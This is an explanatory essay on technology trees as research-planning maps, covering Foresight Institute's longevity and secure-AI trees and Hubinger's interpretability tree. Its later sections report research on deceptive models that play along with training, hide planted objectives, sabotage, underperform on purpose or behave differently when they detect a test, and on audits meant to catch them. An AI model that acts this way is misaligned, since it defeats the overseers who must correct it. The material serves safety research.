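# Technology trees for planning research: Foresight Institute's maps and their counterparts in AI alignment

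## What is a technology tree, and why did Foresight Institute start drawing them?

A technology tree, or tech tree, is a diagram of what people must achieve before they can achieve something else. Most people who know tech trees know them from strategy games. In Sid Meier's *Civilization* (1991), the player leads a people from antiquity to spaceflight and picks one invention at a time to research. In early editions, writing requires the alphabet, and literacy requires writing and a code of laws, so a player who wants literacy has to check the chart to see what to research first. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in San Francisco, began drawing maps of real technologies in 2021, and Allison Duettmann, then its president, used the game to introduce them.

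The comparison is imperfect in one respect. The game's designers made up its tree, so every link in it holds, and a player who does the required research always gets the invention. Anyone who draws a tree for ageing research or nanotechnology is guessing at many of the links and may miss a whole route.

### The basic terms

In a technology tree for renovating a kitchen, the wiring, plaster, cabinets and oven would each be a node. A link between two nodes is a dependency, which means that one node requires the other or gets easier because of it. For example, the plasterer cannot close the wall until the electrician has run the cables behind it. If the electrician isn't free until May, the wiring is the bottleneck, the unsolved node that holds up much of the later work, and getting the cabinets early won't help. A milestone is a node defined precisely enough that people can tell when it has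 been reached and can fund work towards it, such as "the wiring passes inspection" rather than "good electrics".

A link between two boxes can mean that one is necessary for the other, sufficient for it, or merely helpful, and a plain line doesn't show which. Power at the wall is necessary for an electric oven but not sufficient, because the couple still have to buy the oven. A camping stove with a full canister is sufficient for boiling an egg, but not necessary if the neighbours have a hob. A friend who carries cabinets up the stairs is merely helpful, because the kitchen would still get finished without her, but later. Confusing these meanings does more harm in research than in a kitchen, because "this requires that" is often somebody's hunch that no other way exists.

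A technology tree is one kind of roadmap, which is any structured plan for getting from the present state of a field to a goal. One way to draw a tree is to work backward from the goal, asking repeatedly what is required until the answer is something that exists today. A catalogue is looser, sorting a field's problems or organisations into groups without showing what depends on what.

AI researchers have also mapped the problems in their field, mainly in alignment and interpretability. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Interpretability is research on understanding what happens inside a trained AI model.

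### The institute and the problem it saw

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, founded Foresight Institute in 1986, according to its *About* page. It gives grants, prizes and fellowships and runs workshops and seminars, mostly in longevity, neurotechnology, nanotechnology, space and computer security. Foresight Institute's *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022) describes the institute's focus as technologies "too ambitious for legacy funders". A donor that funds work the big agencies don't also has to manage without their reviewers.

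Such a donor, or a graduate student choosing a field, has trouble telling a real bottleneck from a detail that another advance will soon make irrelevant. The couple with the kitchen would confuse the two if they paid a plumber to move the gas pipe and then bought an induction hob. In ageing research, a donor might spend millions on a drug that slows kidney failure shortly before somebody builds a good artificial kidney. A specialist might foresee this, but a newcomer with only a list of worthy projects couldn't tell that one might soon make the other unnecessary.

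Field reports already existed. In *Desci Boston*, the summary of a 2022 talk, Duettmann grants that a report can hold the same information as a tree, but she finds reports tedious to read. She calls the tree "a graphical wikipedia" that shows both ideas and the relationships between them. She adds that it is hard to decide how much detail to include and what to emphasise. Foresight Institute's project page promised that newcomers would learn where a field stands, who the key actors are and what is holding it back, and that grant makers would find the areas "ripe for acceleration". The second promise is much harder to keep, because an overview can be useful with half its links missing, whereas a single missing or mistaken link can lead a funder to put money in the wrong place.

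### From a forum comment to five prototypes

Duettmann described an early version of the plan in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. She was replying to Nathan Young, who had asked which projects could grow to spend $100 million a year. The list of posts in EA Forum's *Megaprojects* dates his question to 6 August 2021, so her reply can't be older than that. It probably precedes the first prototypes, because she writes of something she would like to do.

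In the reply, *Crowdsource + Crowdfund Civilization Tech Map*, Duettmann proposed an interactive map of everything that bears on the long-term flourishing of civilisation, from health and energy to computing and space. Each area would branch into milestones, and each milestone would list existing projects or a request for someone to start one. Visitors could fund either, and anyone could edit the map, as on Wikipedia. She expected the crowd to get the map "very wrong at first" and thought that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could correct it over time. This is only half convincing, because it is much harder to bet on whether a milestone was necessary than on whether somebody will reach it by a certain date, and the proposal does not discuss this problem.

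The next tree, *Longevity Tech Tree Prototype v.3* (King, 2021), was smaller and had one author, Aaron King, who soon became the institute's research director. The chart has a file date of 1 December 2021 and connects nodes ranging from senolytics, drugs meant to clear out aged cells, to mind uploading. The institute also held a session on the subject at its yearly gathering and posted the recording, *Longevity & Rejuvenation Tech Tree* (Foresight Institute, 2022), in January.

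In an article for Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, Duettmann dates the decision to build the trees to early 2022, but King's chart had already reached its third version by then. She may have meant the decision to expand from one chart to a project covering several fields, which would fit what followed, but this is a guess.

By October 2022 the institute counted four core researchers and more than ten regular contributors working on the trees, and it had five prototypes. King continued to lead the longevity tree. Yuanning Feng of Northwestern University led the one for nanotechnology, Maryna Polyakova of the Max Planck Institute the one for brain-computer interfaces, and Romain Fonteyne of the European Space Agency the one for asteroid mining. Ying Tong Lai of the Electric Coin Company led the secure computing tree, which the institute files sometimes under cryptography and sometimes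 under "intelligent cooperation", its term for technologies that help people, and eventually AI systems, to cooperate voluntarily. In *Tech Tree Project*, a short recorded talk, King describes the maps as graph databases, which store items and the links between them. He wants them to give a high-level understanding of all the research and all the companies in each field, an ambitious goal for such a small team.

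### Bounties, tokens and votes

Much of the early planning concerned money, and it bears the marks of its time. In 2022 Duettmann presented the trees largely at events for "decentralised science", a movement to finance and publish research with the tools of cryptocurrency. Foresight co-hosted a programme on the subject at ETHDenver, a conference for users and developers of the Ethereum blockchain. (A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common, so that no single party controls it.)

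Foresight Institute's announcement of that session, *Tech Trees to Crowd Source and Crowd Fund Science*, contains the fullest account of how the trees were meant to direct funding. The institute was considering a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members pool money and vote on its use through software on a blockchain. Researchers would submit challenges that, if solved, would advance their node of the tree. Entrepreneurs would propose projects in response. Experts and funders would then vote, with more weight given to voters with better reputations. In the long run, the institute hoped to connect the trees across fields so that different funders could chart different paths through them. It had not settled how to measure reputation or why experts should give their time, and put both questions to the audience.

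The same session advertised MapsMap, a programming contest for better tree software. According to *The Invitation* (2022), the contest's call for entries, the organisers wanted an app that combined Miro's drawing board, Wikipedia's editing and Kickstarter's funding. It had to be open source, let anyone change the content, and let users define outcomes, milestones and dependencies. The organisers also hoped that several "truths" could coexist in it, so that people who disagreed could split off their own version of a map. This is sensible, but it makes the funding problem worse, because two experts who disagree about a dependency will draw two trees, and the donor will again have to choose between experts.

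The prizes totalled $61,000, including $1,000 for the best constructive criticism of the idea. The call lists the main prize as $30,000 in one place and $50,000 in another, but only $50,000 is consistent with the total. Entries were due on 14 March 2022, though the ETHDenver announcement had said 1 March. The organisers expected only a prototype and hoped its makers would stay on to build the full version.

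By the time of its October report, Foresight Institute had launched a first round of bounties, rewards for solving challenges in the trees, though the report doesn't include their number or size. The staff were still developing comment functions, the first step towards crowdsourcing. They were also working on ways to give a node's funders a stake in the outcome, through either investment syndicates or IP-NFTs, blockchain tokens that carry rights in a piece of intellectual property. They warned that the financial climate made their budget, and therefore their plans, uncertain.

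Duettmann's Boston talk includes a more basic doubt, that a cryptocurrency bounty system would have a narrow user base. That seems right, since a biologist who could solve a problem in the longevity tree may have no interest in tokens, and most of the people at ETHDenver who were interested in tokens weren't biologists.

The prototypes showed only a desired path through each field. The staff also wanted to add nodes for the risks that might arise along the way and for strategies to reduce them. This addition is important for a technology with dangerous uses, because anyone can use the map to find the quickest way to a capability, including people who would misuse it.

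### What the institute built, and what it still shows

Work on the older trees continued for at least two more years. King (2024) presented a revision in *Longevity Tech Tree Update* on 5 November 2024. The next new tree, for secure AI, followed in 2025. It launched no later than June, since Foresight Institute's newsletter *New tech tree for secure AI* also advertises a grant deadline of 30 June.

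This time the arrangement was conventional, with one funder and one curator. In *Tech tree for secure multipolar AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Foresight Institute's staff thank the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, for funding "this final iteration". They credit Linda Petrini, an AI researcher and writer, with building the map on software from a group called Coordination Network. Others also had a say. In its invitation to the launch seminar, *Secure AI Tech Tree Launch*, Foresight mentions community input and promises to explain how people can contribute. Still, the project was much less open-ended than Wikipedia, since Coordination Network's *Foresight Tech Trees* page lists four contributors and marks it as completed.

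Parts of the 2021 proposal survived. The secure AI tree links goals to open challenges and possible solutions, and names the laboratories, companies and projects working on them. It also has a chatbot that guides users through the branches, which the early plans did not include. The proposed funding mechanisms are missing from Foresight's LessWrong post. The post suggests that funders use the map to find out who is working on a capability, but it does not mention bounties, tokens, votes or any way to pay for a node from within the map. The institute does fund AI security through ordinary grants, and as of August 2026, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI* page invited applications every month.

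The page for the five original fields was still online in November 2025. In 2026 the main collection, Foresight Institute's *All Resources*, displayed only the tree for secure AI. It also now defines a tech tree more modestly, as an overview of a field, including its goals and open challenges, so that talent and funders can see how to contribute.

### The trees and Existential Hope

Foresight also runs a programme called Existential Hope, which collects and commissions depictions of good long-term futures through a website, a podcast and, in its early days, digital art. Duettmann founded the website. The 2022 report lists the trees and Existential Hope as separate items under the heading "Beneficial Futures", and the institute's pages do not describe the trees as the programme's technical arm. By 2026 the programme had its own director, Beatrice Erkers, and the surviving tree was part of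 the institute's work on secure AI.

The two do share people. Petrini, who curates the secure AI tree, wrote the programme's 2025 AI Pathways with Erkers. Foresight Institute presented the Pathways as scenarios of two possible futures, one built on powerful AI tools with limited agency and the other on decentralised, defensive technology. The scenarios describe how events might unfold, whereas a technology tree shows which goals must be achieved before others.

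## How are the Foresight trees built, and what do they show?

Builders of a Foresight tree work backward from a long-term goal. Suppose the goal is to preserve a dying patient and revive her decades later. Doctors would have to store a whole body without ruining it. Before that they would probably have to store a single organ, before that a piece of tissue, and before that loose cells, which fertility clinics freeze every day. Listing these five nodes takes a few minutes. It takes longer to ask specialists whether each link holds, for example whether somebody who can store a kidney is any closer to storing a brain, and to redraw the tree when the specialists disagree. Finally, the builders add the laboratories and companies working on each node and the open challenges that slow their progress.

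For the longevity map, King covered hundreds of research organisations, businesses, funds and government agencies, and spoke with dozens of experts. His 2021 chart has more than a hundred nodes, so many of them probably rest on one or two opinions. Those opinions may not be neutral, since a biologist who has spent ten years on senolytics has reason to think senolytics are the way to extend life.

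### The longevity tree

The legend of King's chart sorts the nodes into core technology, longevity technology and general improvement. General improvement presumably means benefits beyond ageing, since the chart includes long-distance space travel and the removal of eye floaters, the specks that drift across the vision.

The nodes for cold storage have a natural order, which includes frozen cells, frozen tissue, vitrified organs, a vitrified body and finally cryonic revival, the goal in the example above. To vitrify an organ, researchers fill it with antifreeze and cool it so that the water in it turns to glass instead of forming ice crystals, which would tear the cells apart. Clinics were already freezing cells when King drew the chart, and researchers have since made partial progress on organs. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys after up to 100 days in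 vitrified storage, and the rats lived. A human kidney is harder to rewarm because it is larger, so the outside warms faster than the middle and the organ can crack.

Some of the intermediate steps in this chain are useful on their own. If surgeons could keep kidneys for months, they would have time to find the best match for each one, and the chart has nodes for both organ storage and an end to the transplant waiting list. A funder who thinks cryonics is absurd might still want to pay for these steps, and might not have noticed them without a map.

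A reader who judges distance by counting boxes will go badly wrong, because the last step is much longer than the others but gets the same kind of box. Storing a whole body is a hard engineering problem with a fairly clear test. Reviving the patient would also mean repairing whatever killed her and the damage from the antifreeze, which nobody knows how to do. The same sheet includes mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. A successful upload would be harder to recognise than a successfully stored kidney, which a surgeon can test by transplanting it, because two people could agree on every fact about the copy and still disagree about whether the patient had survived. King put a question mark after only one label, "General Regeneration?"

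The relationships between the nodes also differ. Storing a whole body may well require the ability to store organs, but "Organic Replacement" is the name of a group that covers replacing cells, tissues and organs, and nobody can achieve it separately from those.

Ending the transplant waiting list is different again, because there are several ways to do it. Hospitals could store organs for longer, print them, grow them in pigs or use artificial ones, and King has a node for each. If any one of these would be enough, none is a bottleneck, because the others could still work if it failed. A donor who takes the same lines to mean that all four are necessary will mistakenly see four bottlenecks. Engineers who draw fault trees, diagrams of how a machine can fail, avoid this confusion by marking each junction "and" or "or". King's legend defines the kinds of node but not the kinds of link.

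A second page shows how a reader might zoom in on one node, using the example of the microbiome, the bacteria and other microbes that live in and on the body. King divides the subject into mechanisms, diagnostics and interventions. The page covers the microbes of the gut, skin, mouth, nose and vagina, and conditions including diabetes, psoriasis and tonsil stones. The interventions include a change of diet and a microbiome transplant, in which doctors give a patient microbes from a healthy donor. King also lists about a dozen laboratories and institutions, four companies and several advocacy groups.

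This may be the most useful page for a newcomer, who could contact the listed laboratories right away, but it also goes out of date fastest. One of the four companies, uBiome, went bankrupt in 2019, two years before the date on the chart. The chart was only a prototype, but this is about the easiest kind of mistake to catch, and a mistaken link between two technologies could stay on the map for years.

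Some nodes are much better suited to planning than others. Foresight Institute suggested eleven "journeys", or sample paths for visitors, on its page for the five original trees. One concerns measuring autophagy, the process by which cells digest their own worn-out parts, and King's chart has a node for measuring it in living bodies. This node suits planning because it is narrow and people could tell when somebody had done it. It also matters for other nodes, since a company with a drug meant to increase autophagy needs a way to find out whether the drug works in patients. Another journey, on terraforming, is about building large mirrors to control a planet's temperature, and a funder would find it hard to know where to begin.

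### What remains of the neurotechnology tree

None of the eleven journeys is about neurotechnology, and little else remains of the neurotechnology tree. Duettmann, King and Miyazono describe it in *DAOs & Tech trees to Fund Nano, Bio, Neurotech* as a tree for brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain directly to a machine. The advisers listed on the project page include the chief executive of E11 Bio, which develops methods for mapping brains, and a co-founder of CarbonCopies, which promotes research on emulating brains in computers. Foresight Institute still works in the field, and in October 2026 its *Neurotechnology* page offered workshops, recorded talks and fellowships, but no tree.

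*Neuroscience tech tree* (2022), a blog post from an independent project with Kevin Kermani Nejad, gives some idea of the difficulty. It was inspired by a longevity tree, and is more a classification than a map of dependencies. It divides the nervous system by scale, from proteins through cells and neurons to whole nervous systems. For each scale, it asks how researchers could get data in, get data out, or improve the experimental system, which may be a simulation. Patch clamps, for instance, help get data out by recording the electrical activity of a single cell.

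The post states its main assumption, that progress will come from technologies people can already imagine, as they become cheaper and better, and not from something nobody has thought of. Any tree drawn by working backward relies on the same assumption, because its builder can't add a node for an idea she has never had. The post proposes testing the assumption by checking how well past advances would have fitted into the classification.

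Optogenetics, a method of switching neurons on and off with light, would be a good test case for technology trees. Francis Crick suggested in 1999 that light would be the ideal signal for this, though he thought the idea far-fetched. Six years later, researchers did it with a light-sensitive protein from algae. A tree from 1999 could have included the goal, but it would have been very unlikely to include the route that worked. A funder would learn much more about technology trees from a few dozen such cases than from another tree. The post is a self-described "chaotic draft", and its validation section contains only the word "todo".

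### The secure AI tree

The full name of the 2025 tree is the Secure Multipolar AI Tech Tree. A multipolar world is one in which many people, companies and states own powerful AI systems and none of them dominates the rest. Linda Petrini organised it around five goals, which *Tech tree for secure multipolar AI* lists:

- cooperation among AI systems and with people
- ways to work together on AI without exposing private data
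- AI that withstands attacks and works reliably
- AI that outsiders can inspect and check
- alignment of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own

Each goal branches into capabilities, the technologies people would have to build to make progress on it. The capabilities, drawn in black, lead to open challenges in orange and possible solutions in green.

The branch on privacy-preserving collaboration includes two capabilities, secure multi-party computation and federated learning. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate something together without showing one another their data. Suppose three hospitals had 12, 7 and 20 patients with a bad reaction to a drug. They want to know how many there were in total, but none wants to reveal its own number. Each hospital splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of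 the others.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 | −33 | 5 | 12 |
| Hospital B | −10 | 25 | −8 | 7 |
| Hospital C | 3 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtotal | 33 | −7 | 13 | 39 |

Each hospital sees only the pieces in its own column, adds them up and announces the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to 39, the correct answer. Hospital A still doesn't know whether hospital B had 7 cases or 17.

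Federated learning lets the hospitals train an AI model together without moving patient records. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and returns only the changes to the model, which the coordinator averages. According to OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies*, both techniques can improve models while keeping the use of input data confidential and minimal. The report treats sharing the models themselves as a separate use and lists other tools for it, such as homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data.

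A well-known weakness of federated learning is that the changes a hospital sends back can reveal a good deal about its records. Researchers have reconstructed training images from such changes alone. One remedy is for the hospitals to split their changes the way they split the numbers in the table, so that the coordinator learns only the sum. On a map like Petrini's, federated learning would be a black node, the leak an orange one and the splitting a green one.

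The branch then leads to people and organisations, including OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source software for this kind of collaboration. OpenMined's *The missing layer for collective intelligence* describes a system in which data stay with their owners, who decide who may use them, for what purpose and at what price. A student with a vague interest in privacy can use the branch to find a technique to learn and an organisation to apply to.

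The links are easier to read here than in the longevity chart because the colours show what each one means. A link from a goal to a capability means that progress on the goal requires the capability. Orange nodes are obstacles, and green nodes are remedies that may or may not work. But the LessWrong post describes no link showing that one capability must come before another. A funder can use the tree to learn what is wrong with federated learning, but not to decide whether to fund it before or after something else. In this respect the tree is close to a catalogue, whereas the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used links more strictly in his 2022 tree for interpretability.

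The chatbot partly makes up for the size of the map by letting users ask about an organisation's projects or request papers on a challenge. One challenge in the tree is that AI agents that learn alongside one another may become selfish, or keep changing their behaviour, instead of settling into stable cooperation. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road keep changing their behaviour in this way if both reverse to make room, then both drive forward, then both reverse again. A researcher who picks this challenge on the map can ask the chatbot who is working on it and what they have tried.

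The map may still change. Coordination Network lists two versions of the Foresight trees as completed and a third as active.

### Trask's objection

The most substantial criticism of the tree comes from *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, a talk for one of the institute's seminar groups by Andrew Trask, the founder of OpenMined and a researcher at DeepMind. Trask calls the tree one of the clearest and most complete taxonomies of the ingredients of secure AI. But he argues that each ingredient has problems when used alone, and that the solutions almost always combine it with something from another branch. His complaint is that the tree includes many of these pairings but doesn't show what putting them all together would produce.

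This gap is serious because solutions used together can interfere with each other. When the hospitals split up their changes to the model, the coordinator can no longer read any one hospital's contribution. This protects privacy, but it also keeps the coordinator from identifying a hospital that sends false changes to sabotage the model. A reader who goes through the branches one at a time could easily miss that a node under privacy worsens a problem under security.

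Trask proposes combining the deep learning, cryptography and distributed systems on the tree into a single design. He argues that, in theory, this design would address many of the main problems under all five goals. His claim is most plausible for privacy and verification. Cryptography can prove that a particular program ran on particular data, but not that the program has good aims, so the goal of aligned agents seems to need something more.

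Even if the design works, people need a reason to build and adopt it. Trask asks what incentives would lead them to do so, what prevents those incentives, and how to overcome the obstacles. Each of the hospitals, for example, would have to pay for staff and accept some legal risk, while much of the benefit would go to the others. A hospital that expects the others to go ahead anyway may prefer to wait. Trask thinks incentives may be the last major hurdle to wide adoption. He has worked on an integrated system of this kind for about a decade, so he knows the parts well, but he also has a stake in the conclusion that they combine into what he is building.

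### The people outside the system

A LessWrong commenter who admitted to not having read the tree asked how its makers would stop AIs that operate entirely outside the system. The commenter worried that someone who owned an AGI, an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, might refuse to cooperate with anybody and use it to develop a far more capable system. Preventing this would require keeping every private group from getting enough computer chips, and the number needed falls as algorithms improve. The commenter added that robots might eventually build chips in hidden factories, which would limit how long any such plan could work.

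Incentives alone wouldn't solve this problem, because one owner of powerful AI may be enough to cause a disaster even if ninety-nine others cooperate. The tree is still useful, since secure and verifiable systems would help the ninety-nine defend themselves, but achieving all five goals might not be enough to make a multipolar world safe.

Another reader put the question to the tree's own chatbot and posted the answer. According to the answer, no technical or governance scheme could reliably stop every private group, and ruling out secret efforts would require either surveillance everywhere or global control over computing power, models and researchers. A further reply called the answer sycophantic and pointed out that controlling just one of the three would be enough.

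The reply is right if a secret project needs all three, because lacking any one would then stop it. It is less convincing if one can replace another, for instance if better researchers can manage with fewer chips. The chatbot had confused what a secret project requires with what it would take to stop one, a mistake that a map of dependencies ought to prevent. Another commenter asked whether the approach would help with a single dominant superintelligence, and got no answer.

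## How have interpretability and alignment researchers mapped their own problems?

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) has only eight nodes, but he gives reasons for nearly every link between them. Hubinger, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, starts from how models are made. Developers run a training program that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, a little at a time, until its answers score well, rather than writing its aims into it. If nobody can see how these adjustments change the model internally, developers have to get the training right on the first try. Hubinger is sceptical that people get almost anything right that way, so he wants tools that would let developers watch the training and correct it.

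An arrow in his diagram means that one node requires another, but the required node may not be enough on its own. He also puts harder nodes lower on the page, so readers can distinguish how hard a node is from what it depends on, which they can't do with King's longevity chart.

### The distinctions behind the levels

Hubinger distinguishes best-case transparency, where researchers understand some chosen part of a model, from worst-case transparency, where they can establish a property of the whole model, for instance that no part of it pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Worst-case transparency requires a method that covers every part of the model. Alignment mostly needs this kind, because one dangerous part is enough to make the whole model dangerous.

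Researchers can inspect a finished model or study its training to learn why a part developed. They can also train the model on a tool's readings, which is harder. Hubinger's example is a model that has the goal of getting gold coins. Developers could try to remove this goal by penalising the model whenever a tool detects it, but the model may keep the goal and no longer set off the tool. A tool is robust to training if its readings stay reliable when developers train on them.

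Hubinger also separates deceptive models from the rest, meaning models that understand enough about their training to play along with it while having other aims. A chatbot that gives a customer a false delivery date isn't deceptive in this sense.

| Level | Question | What it requires, according to Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | Can researchers understand single parts of a finished model? | Nothing earlier on the tree |
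| 2. Best-case training process | Can they understand how and why those parts develop? | Level 1 |
| 3. Best-case, robust to training | Do tools for single parts stay accurate when developers train on their readings? | Level 2, he expects |
| 4. Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models | Can researchers tell whether a property exists anywhere in a model? | Level 1, with level 3 as the likely easiest route |
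| 5. Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models | Can they understand why such a property develops? | Levels 2 and 4 |
| 6. Worst-case, robust to training, non-deceptive models | Can developers reliably keep a model from thinking in a particular way? | Level 3 |
| 7. Worst-case training process, deceptive models | Can researchers detect deception as it develops? | Extends level 5 to deceptive models |
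| 8. Worst-case, robust to training, deceptive models | Can developers train deception out of a model that has it? | Extends level 6 to deceptive models |

In 2022 most of the progress was on level 1. Hubinger's main example for level 2 is the induction head, a component that continues patterns. If "Dr Okafor" appears early in a text, the component makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Dr". Researchers had found that almost all language models of the usual design develop such components suddenly during training. Hubinger considered progress on level 3 "essentially nonexistent".

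Hubinger includes inspecting a finished deceptive model in level 7 instead of giving it a separate level, because he suspects that researchers could do it only by understanding how the model developed. A commenter called this choice brittle because it depends on a hunch that there is no other way.

### Why level 6 is the tipping point

At level 4, developers could find an unintended goal in a model but couldn't be sure of removing it, because training against the tool might only hide it. At level 6 they could remove it, and this is where Hubinger starts to believe that a solution to alignment is "solidly within reach". They would still need to know which properties to ask for, but he considers that the easier problem.

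This seems to leave out the models Hubinger worries about most, since level 6 doesn't cover deceptive ones. He proposes finding something that deception requires and keeping the model from ever developing it. A model that behaves well now to pursue other aims later presumably has to plan far ahead. If developers could guarantee that a model never plans beyond the current conversation, it might never become deceptive, and they could do without levels 7 and 8. When a commenter said that level 8 is more than developers need, Hubinger agreed and pointed to this argument.

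The argument relies on deception requiring long-range planning, a dependency that isn't on the tree. Hubinger concedes that the method could fail if a model can become deceptive some other way. He also says a model with a short horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself, and so act much like one that plans ahead. If deception doesn't require long-range planning, and no other precursor takes the place of such planning, developers still need level 7.

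He thinks level 7 is harder than level 6 because training is a simple procedure that works in small steps, whereas a deceptive model could cleverly look for ways around the tools. Levels 4 and 5 would lose much of their value if developers couldn't rule out deception, because they couldn't tell whether to trust their tools' results.

### How strict are the links?

Hubinger insists that the dependencies are real and concludes that the lowest levels are probably the most important to solve now. But he also writes that researchers can attack level 4 directly, and he recommends doing so through auditing games, in which some people plant a flaw in a model and others try to find it. He expects no level to be all-or-nothing, so researchers will solve parts of different levels in a mixed order. An arrow between levels therefore means only that progress on one should speed up work on the next.

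If level 4 requires level 1, a donor should pay for work on single components and leave auditing games for later. If level 1 only speeds up level 4, she might do better to start with the games, especially since Hubinger expects them to help with level 1 too. She could quote his post in support of either choice.

He links level 1 to level 4 partly because researchers could explain a model part by part until they had explained all of it. But this is only one possible route, and he doubts it is the easiest, so it doesn't show that level 4 requires level 1. His other, better reason is that people who don't know what a real explanation of one part looks like can easily fool themselves about the whole. They might build a tool that detects hidden goals, but they wouldn't know when to trust it.

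The link from level 2 to level 3 is weaker. Hubinger argues that understanding each change as training makes it is the best way to keep training from exploiting flaws in a tool, but there may be other ways.

One commenter doubted both links, expecting that explaining single parts would do little to solve the hard part of explaining the whole, and that studying training would do little to make tools robust. The commenter proposed other foundations. Researchers would first learn to divide a network into sections that affect one another only through a narrow channel, so that they could rule out every other influence. They would then learn to match structures inside the network to the things in the world they represent. Hubinger's reply didn't settle which links hold, but he said he would be very happy if people drew rival trees for the field to compare.

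Another commenter objected that the tree ignores how models change. Researchers might quickly reach level 6 for small networks that read handwritten digits, but this might not help with language models. Much larger models, new designs and new training methods could each make the field lose a level it had already reached. Organ storage doesn't have this problem, since a surgeon who can store a kidney this year can still do it next year.

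### The auditing experiments

Researchers have since played the games Hubinger recommended. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers wouldn't want, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

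The result supports Hubinger's view that people can work on level 4 directly, since it came in 2025, when nobody could explain most parts of a large language model. It is also some evidence against a strict reading of his arrow from level 1. But the teams didn't reach level 4. They were looking for an objective that the experimenters had planted, and one team missed it. Level 4 would require showing that an ordinary model has no such objective anywhere, which is much harder than finding one that exists.

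A team of people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

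With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without reading the model's internal activity. It used a second AI model to write the beginnings of many texts, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that read internal activity helped with some models, but did worse on average than chat alone on the models most effectively trained against confessing.

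In one case the hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws on AI. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable concepts, and in 15 with the text-continuation tool.

These numbers are evidence against the assumption that seeing inside the model is always the bottleneck. It often isn't for planted behaviours that show up in what a model writes, but it may be for others. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which auditors without access to the internals failed to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. The investigator also often left its tool unused or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Hubinger's tree has no node for turning a tool's output into a correct diagnosis, and it probably needs one.

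Anthropic's auditors still use a distinction like his between deceptive and non-deceptive models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a study that Hubinger worked on, a person and an AI auditor together identified three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and flagged neither of two harmless models. Five models is a very small sample, and the result applies only to open sabotage, so levels 7 and 8 remain untested. None of these experiments trained a model against the readings of an interpretability tool either, so the links to levels 3 and 6, on which the tipping point depends, are also untested.

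### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had largely given up ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its answers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team says it now picks problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, favours those that suit its skills, and measures progress by experiment. It calls this approach pragmatic interpretability.

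In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda names Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That model could often tell a test from real use, which made its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal signals that it was being tested and checked whether it then behaved worse. They didn't need to know how most of the model's parts worked, so they got a useful safety result without level 1.

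Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued something close to the lower levels of the tree, breaking networks into understandable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who rely on reading it may miss trouble. Another is that Claude and other models have misbehaved towards real people and computer systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, though Lindsey doesn't consider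 them reliable enough to be the main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate activations, the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text, into words. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of activations, and another learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. If the rebuilt list is close to the original, the description presumably kept the important information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. The method doesn't require taking the model apart first, so it looks like progress towards level 4 that bypasses level 1.

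However, a close reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* used a smaller model and deliberately started the describing copy off with implausible statements. After training, the reconstruction was nearly as accurate as usual, but 99.3% of the statements were still implausible. This is the kind of mistake Hubinger feared. The method partly resisted milder kinds of bad starting material, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings independently. Researchers can evidently build tools for level 4 before they finish level 1, but they need level 1 or another independent check to trust the answers.

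Level 1 may be more achievable than it looked when the two teams changed course. Many researchers had stopped studying single neurons, the small units of a network, because so many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one early image model, the same neuron fired for the face of a cat and the front of a car. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) attributes this to flaws in the design of early networks and weak tools for studying them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that early image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

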